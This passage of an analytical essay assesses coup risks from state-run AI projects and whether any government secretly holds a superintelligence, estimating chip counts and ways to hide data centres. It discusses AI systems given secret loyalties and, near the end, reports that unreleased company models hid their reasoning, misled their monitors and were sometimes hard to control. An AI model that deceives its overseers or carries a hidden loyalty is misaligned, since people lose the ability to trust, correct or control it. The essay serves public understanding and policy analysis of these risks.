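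It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a corrupted run might set them back only weeks. Bombing the data centre would set them back much further, but it would also be an act of war against a nuclear power, and the builders might gamble that no rival would dare. The threat is most credible against a single very large, well-known site, which a Manhattan Project for AI would probably need. It is less credible against research spread over many commercial data centres.

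### When nobody is left to refuse

Whoever runs the project might also be a danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A general who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to surround the building, officers to pass on the order, and officials to keep the state running the next day. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. If AI systems do these jobs and obey only the general, he no longer has to persuade anyone.

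Someone who helps train a military system could also give it a secret loyalty that doesn't appear in tests. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist. A single state project would make this easier, because a few people with clearances would control the best AI in the country.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that the head of a private AI laboratory could overthrow the US government without the employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He would rather trust the state because it has courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. But generals can only refuse orders that pass through them. If the army becomes as automated as he expects the laboratories to be, the state-run project he proposes would weaken one of the checks he relies on.

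His best reply is that leaving control to companies would be worse. Companies have no internal elections or independent courts, and he points out that the special governance arrangements at AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a good argument for government oversight of the companies but a much weaker one for merging them, since competing laboratories can at least check one another.

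Davidson and his co-authors want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, and to have their systems audited for secret loyalties. They also want more than one institution to have access to the most advanced models, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a president asked for a plan to arrest opposition legislators, a model trained to follow these rules would refuse. If the army used models from three companies, anyone plotting to seize power would have to get around the safeguards on enough of them to keep control.

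The Pentagon now has several suppliers, but it has moved toward models that refuse less. It asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", and the appeals court in Washington accepted its argument that training a model to refuse tasks can make a supplier a security risk. The "any lawful use" standard doesn't permit a coup, but a contract can't stop a model from obeying an illegal order, and the plotters might control the court by the time it ruled.

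Commanders have a serious objection to trained refusals, which is that a model could get soldiers killed by mistaking a lawful order for part of a coup. A narrow rule would reduce this risk. For example, it could stop a model from helping to use force against the country's own legislature or courts without restricting foreign operations. Even that rule would be hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when two people might each claim to be the lawful president and the model would have to work out which one to obey.

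Sharing copies of the model with more institutions also gives spies more places to steal it from. Legislators and auditors could instead use the model through a secure connection without holding its weights, which would reduce the risk of theft but leave them dependent on whoever runs the computers.

It would be easier to agree on safeguards now than after someone has the power they are meant to limit, though it is fair to object that all this is a long way off. People still chose the targets in Iran, and no language model can physically occupy a parliament.

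The 2026 defence act contains a few relevant protections. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its normal review of an autonomous weapon. The steering committee must consider how people could override AI, which would help against a faulty system but not against a plotter with the authority to order the override. The Pentagon must also assess its major AI systems by January 2028, except those that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. A model reserved for a dozen top government officials would not have to be assessed.

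## Does any state secretly have a weaponised superintelligence?

No direct evidence of a weaponised superintelligence appears to be public, and few people claim under their own name that a state has one. The belief spreads mostly by word of mouth. In *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the original poster doubted the claim but had met people outside the AI field who believed it. One commenter complained that such stories always come from people who can't say where they heard them.

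### Three versions of the claim

Some people who suspect a secret AI weapon mean only that armies and spies use familiar models in ways they don't admit. This is almost certainly true, since the United States runs commercial models on classified networks and withholds most of what it does with them. But such use doesn't require a model better than the ones on sale.

Others think governments have stronger models than the companies have released, but the Pentagon's Claude is likely to be behind the public version, because the Pentagon tests each finished version before deciding whether to install it. An anonymous post, AI Digest's *Anthropic's Custom Claude Model For The Pentagon* (2026), says the Pentagon's Claude is one or two generations ahead. It argues that the Pentagon's copy runs on dedicated machines instead of sharing them with millions of customers, and that AI companies always have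 better models than they have released. Both points are plausible, but they don't show that the Pentagon has a better model. Dedicated machines may let a model work longer on a problem, which can improve its answers, but it is still the same model. A company with a better model also hasn't necessarily given it to the Pentagon.

The boldest claim is that a state has built a superintelligence or taken one from somebody else. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, names a possible location for such a project. Beijing Military City is a high-security complex about ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. Webster argues that its official purpose would explain the guards, that it has room for an enormous data centre, and that a nearby lake could cool the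 chips and partly mask their heat. He also says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. Plenty of other large military bases near water would suit a secret project too, and China would want a hardened command centre whether or not it was building AGI.

### How many chips a secret project would need

Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build a superintelligence. The best guide is the training of today's largest models, because a system far beyond them would probably need at least as much, unless its builders had found a much cheaper method. The number of chips follows from a simple formula:

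chips = training compute ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5×10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit of comparison, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4×10¹⁴ is more realistic. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip would complete about 3.5×10²¹ operations, so a run of that size would need about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, they would draw about 200 megawatts (MW).

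For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Models more recent than Grok 4 have probably used more compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest training run in December 2026 would be about ten times as big as Grok 4's, or 5×10²⁷ operations. By the formula, that run would need 1.45 million H100s and 2,000 MW of power.

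Newer chips would use less electricity. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the data centre with the most AI computing power in the world, has the equivalent of well over a million H100s and needs about 946 MW. A run of 5×10²⁷ operations would occupy the entire site for about four months.

The growth may have been less steady than that, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computing power to pre-train GPT-5 than it used for the model's predecessor. In the same article, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, which is consistent with the formula's result of about 290,000 chips for 100 days.

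A laboratory also needs chips for the experiments that come before the main training run. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to use half of them for three months on one model. A secret laboratory would not need chips to serve customers, but it would still need them for experiments.

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy would fit on two servers with eight chips each, and a hundred copies would need 1,600 chips.

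| Task | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| A 100-day run in December 2026, if the growth continued | 1.45 million | 2,000 MW, or about 1,200 MW with newer chips |
| Running 100 copies of a finished model with a trillion parameters | 1,600 | 2 MW |

A state that wanted to build a superintelligence would therefore have much more to hide than a state that had somehow acquired one.

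### Chips, money and people

A state could probably obtain 145,000 chips without the public finding out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of AI treaty enforcement, cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These chips surely have many owners, but sales data can't rule out that one is a secret government project.

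Smuggling makes it even harder to be confident. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, in breach of US export controls. Even the low end is twice what a training run like Grok 4's would need. The estimate starts from indictments and news investigations, so outsiders do notice much of this trade, but they often can't find out where the chips ended up.

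Collecting 1.45 million chips in secret would be much harder. That is more than the entire million chips Koopmanschap and Barten count as unaccounted for, and nearly three quarters of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Chinese companies don't have chips to spare. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's computing power was in data centres it rented abroad. A secret programme on that scale would have to take chips from the companies China relies on to compete with America, and their models would be visibly worse.

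According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. At the same cost per H100, a site for 145,000 would cost about $7 billion. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave US intelligence agencies $76.5 billion through their main budget and $29.8 billion through the military intelligence budget. Only these totals are public, so officials could plausibly hide $7 billion over several years.

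They would find it harder to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion in a year, more than a third of the two intelligence budgets combined. A secret laboratory that trained an excellent model in 2025 but couldn't match this spending would probably have fallen behind by now. The test doesn't work for China, which doesn't publish a comparable intelligence budget.

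Staff might be the hardest thing to hide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted a state-run project in 2024, imagined it moving a few hundred researchers to a secure site. That is a small number, but top AI researchers tend to know one another, and their employers pay a great deal to keep them. If 50 of them resigned in the same year and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would notice.

### Could a state hide the data centre?

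Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that this equipment makes large data centres easy to find in satellite images.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI's analysts counted and measured the cooling units visible from above to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and so roughly how much power the chips used. They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, and checked the power figure against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

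But Huawei had announced the site, so the analysts knew where to look. Finding a site that nobody has announced is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all of the smaller ones in the sample. They conclude from this that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is hiding them, but note that this threshold rests on a single analysis.

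A large site is harder to rule out if a state is deliberately hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A site for 145,000 is above that range, but not by enough to give much reassurance, because so little is known about how well concealment works.

Researchers have suggested several ways a state could hide a large AI site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate more than 100 MW, so a state could power a large site without using the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a large model on the seabed, but that keeping the hardware working there would be extremely hard. It describes a mine as more practical,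 and an ordinary industrial building as easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

A state could also divide the work among twenty sites with about 7,000 chips each, which would keep each site at or just under the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The chips would have to exchange data over long distances, which slows training, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training models across many smaller sites. Each site would also need its own guards, technicians and electricians, any of whom might talk.

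A state may find it easiest to hide what a data centre is used for rather than the building itself. In September 2026, Epoch AI said in *AI data centers* that it tracked 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Even at those sites, outsiders often don't know who is using the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that deals between AI companies and data centre owners are sometimes secret. If an intelligence agency rented half of a commercial site through a front company, satellite images would show only a busy data centre. The owner would know it had a large customer, but perhaps not what that customer was training.

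Satellite tracking is therefore good evidence against a hidden project as large as Colossus 2 on a site of its own. It is weaker evidence against a project the size of Grok 4's training run, and almost no evidence against a state running a finished model on 1,600 chips. Intelligence agencies can look for such sites with better satellites, intercepted messages and spies, but they would probably not publish what they found.

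### How governments behave

If the Pentagon had a superintelligence, much of its behaviour since 2025 would be hard to explain. It rents commercial models, pays their makers to warn it about the next ones, and kept using Claude for months after it banned Anthropic as a supplier. Gizmodo's *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks, Much to Pentagon's Pleasure* reported that when news of Anthropic's Mythos model leaked, the Pentagon's Emil Michael posted, "Is it not clear yet that we have a problem here?" Michael was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so he may only have wanted to criticise the company. Still, it would be odd for him to worry about Mythos if he knew his own side had something far better.

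The war with Iran is also evidence against a hidden American superintelligence. American forces reportedly bombed the school in Minab because of an outdated record, an error that a machine far better than the best human analysts should have caught. Its owners might have held it back to protect the secret, as Britain limited its use of decoded German messages in the Second World War, but Britain still used those messages enough to make a difference to the war.

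Junior officials who buy chatbots probably wouldn't know about a secret weapon programme in another department. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who threatened to use emergency powers to get unrestricted access to Claude and would be among the first to hear of such a weapon. He might have staged the dispute as cover, but that would have meant accepting two lawsuits and months of work to remove Claude from secret systems during a war.

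An agency could have hidden its project from the defense secretary as well. Nobody can disprove this, but hiding the weapon from more people makes it less useful, since a defense secretary who doesn't know about a superintelligence can't use it to fight a war.

China's behaviour is harder to interpret because outsiders see less of it. Its army has issued tenders that mention DeepSeek, a model anyone can download, and its companies rely heavily on rented and smuggled chips. This looks like a country trying to catch up. But it is weaker evidence against a secret superintelligence than the American record, because those companies and purchasing offices might know nothing about a programme run directly by the Communist Party's leaders.

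### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a state keeping an enormous project secret. It cost about $2 billion at the time and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. So a large workforce doesn't make secrecy impossible, because people can build a factory or wire a data centre without knowing what it is for.

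But the secret got out in several ways. In March 1944, a Cleveland newspaper described a closed town in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. Two of the project's physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

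The project's secrecy therefore worked much better against the American public than against the rival that mattered most. A modern AI project might likewise stay hidden from the public for a few years while Chinese or American intelligence knew a good deal about it. A rival government that found out might stay quiet to protect its sources, so other governments' silence doesn't prove that no such project exists.

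The comparison supports the sceptics in one respect. In 1942 no industry was selling atomic energy to the public, so the government could take over the whole field. A secret project today would have to outdo several companies that publish results, compete for the same staff and buy most of the chips.

### A cheaper method

The best argument for a hidden superintelligence is that its builders may have found a method that needs far fewer chips. All the calculations above assume that they train models roughly the way the companies do.

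Better methods have made a large difference before. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text after pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was much more capable, so most of the progress must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. Those later stages also use a lot of computing power, but OpenAI clearly got more out of a similar starting point.

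A secret laboratory would need a far bigger advantage. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s, the low end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out. In 100 days they would complete about 3.5×10²⁵ operations. The laboratory's method would have to be about 14 times as efficient as xAI's to match Grok 4, and about 145 times as efficient to match a training run ten times as large. Even that would only bring it level with the companies.

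Cryptography is the best precedent for this kind of secret. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Three years later his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it, in what he later said was about half an hour. Academics in America published essentially the same method in 1977, and it now protects much of the internet. GCHQ didn't reveal its own discovery until 1997.

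The NSA kept an even longer lead. It understood differential cryptanalysis, a powerful mathematical attack on certain ciphers, some 16 years before most of the world's experts. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered the attack while designing a cipher that became an American standard, and strengthened the design against it. The NSA already knew about the attack and asked IBM to keep quiet. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990, and IBM's account became public in 1994.

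These cases prove that an intelligence agency can be years ahead and keep it secret. Little leaked because the discoveries were ideas. Cocks needed no factory, no suppliers and almost no colleagues. An idea for training AI could come from just as few people, but they would still need chips to find out whether it works on a large model.

The NSA's old lead also depended on advantages it doesn't have in AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that in the last century the agency had by far the most money for cryptography and first choice of the talent. In AI, the companies now have both, and they can test a new idea on a million chips. They have also begun to compete with the NSA in its speciality, finding weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

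The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how long a small hidden project would take. In its Plan A scenario, America and China agree to inspect each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that inspectors in this scenario can find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The group's forecasters assume that inspectors would also limit the open research such a state could learn from, so a project today might move faster. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the forecasters' uncertainty as substantial and says that team members had different intuitions. The estimate is still useful because it comes from people who expect superintelligence soon and take covert projects seriously.

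A secret shortcut therefore can't be ruled out, but there is no known evidence of one, and it would require a discovery that thousands of well-funded researchers elsewhere had missed.

### Taking a company's model

A state could avoid nearly all of these difficulties by taking a model that a company had already trained. It would need the weights and enough chips to run them, and as the table shows, the chips could fit in a building that wouldn't stand out in satellite images. After Hegseth's threat against Anthropic, it's plausible that a government would take control of a company's model.

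A state could also secretly acquire an advanced model by stealing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that stealing an American model could be far more attractive to a rival than building one, because training costs so much and export controls limit the supply of chips. The company would still have its own copy, so it might never notice the theft.

The resource test can't rule out any of this. But a state that takes a company's model gets only what the company has made. The state can remove the safeguards, train the model further on secret data and run it on chips it shares with no one. These changes might make the model much more dangerous, but they probably wouldn't turn an ordinary frontier model into a superintelligence. A state could seize or steal a superintelligence only if a company had already built one.

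### The strongest models inside the companies

Companies do have models that are stronger than the ones they sell. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. A year later, Anthropic confirmed that it had an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that its staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding and generating data. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

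On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources described internal systems that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that in some tests the systems had been difficult, or at times impossible, to control.

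The companies didn't dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. In some areas of mathematics, the strongest internal models have gone beyond what any person had managed. A superintelligence would have to do this in nearly all intellectual work. One researcher warned Axios about what will happen if developers keep making models smarter "such that they're actually smarter than us", which suggests that this person didn't think they had reached that point.

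Stronger internal models are confirmed to exist, and there are reports of trouble controlling them. This makes the claim of early government access more plausible, because there is something better than the public versions for a government to ask for, but it doesn't show that any government has these models. The NSA's reported use of Mythos before it was available to the public is an example of how such access might work.

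Officials aren't guaranteed even early access. The America First Policy Institute complains of an "undisclosed-models loophole", in which a company can use a powerful model internally without telling the government. It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026 and never faced export controls. The institute wants companies to disclose any system that matches or exceeds their best, at any stage of development, which suggests that officials don't already see everything the laboratories have.

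The gap could grow if companies keep their best models in-house. The public would then have no later release to compare with, and would find it harder to tell what a government had obtained. An agency could have a far better model than the public for years without building it.

The Axios report also shows how hard it is to keep a secret in this field. More than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions spoke to one news outlet about some of the most sensitive work at two companies. A state that wanted to build a superintelligence would have to hire many of its researchers from the same small group, and any who were as worried as these employees might also talk.
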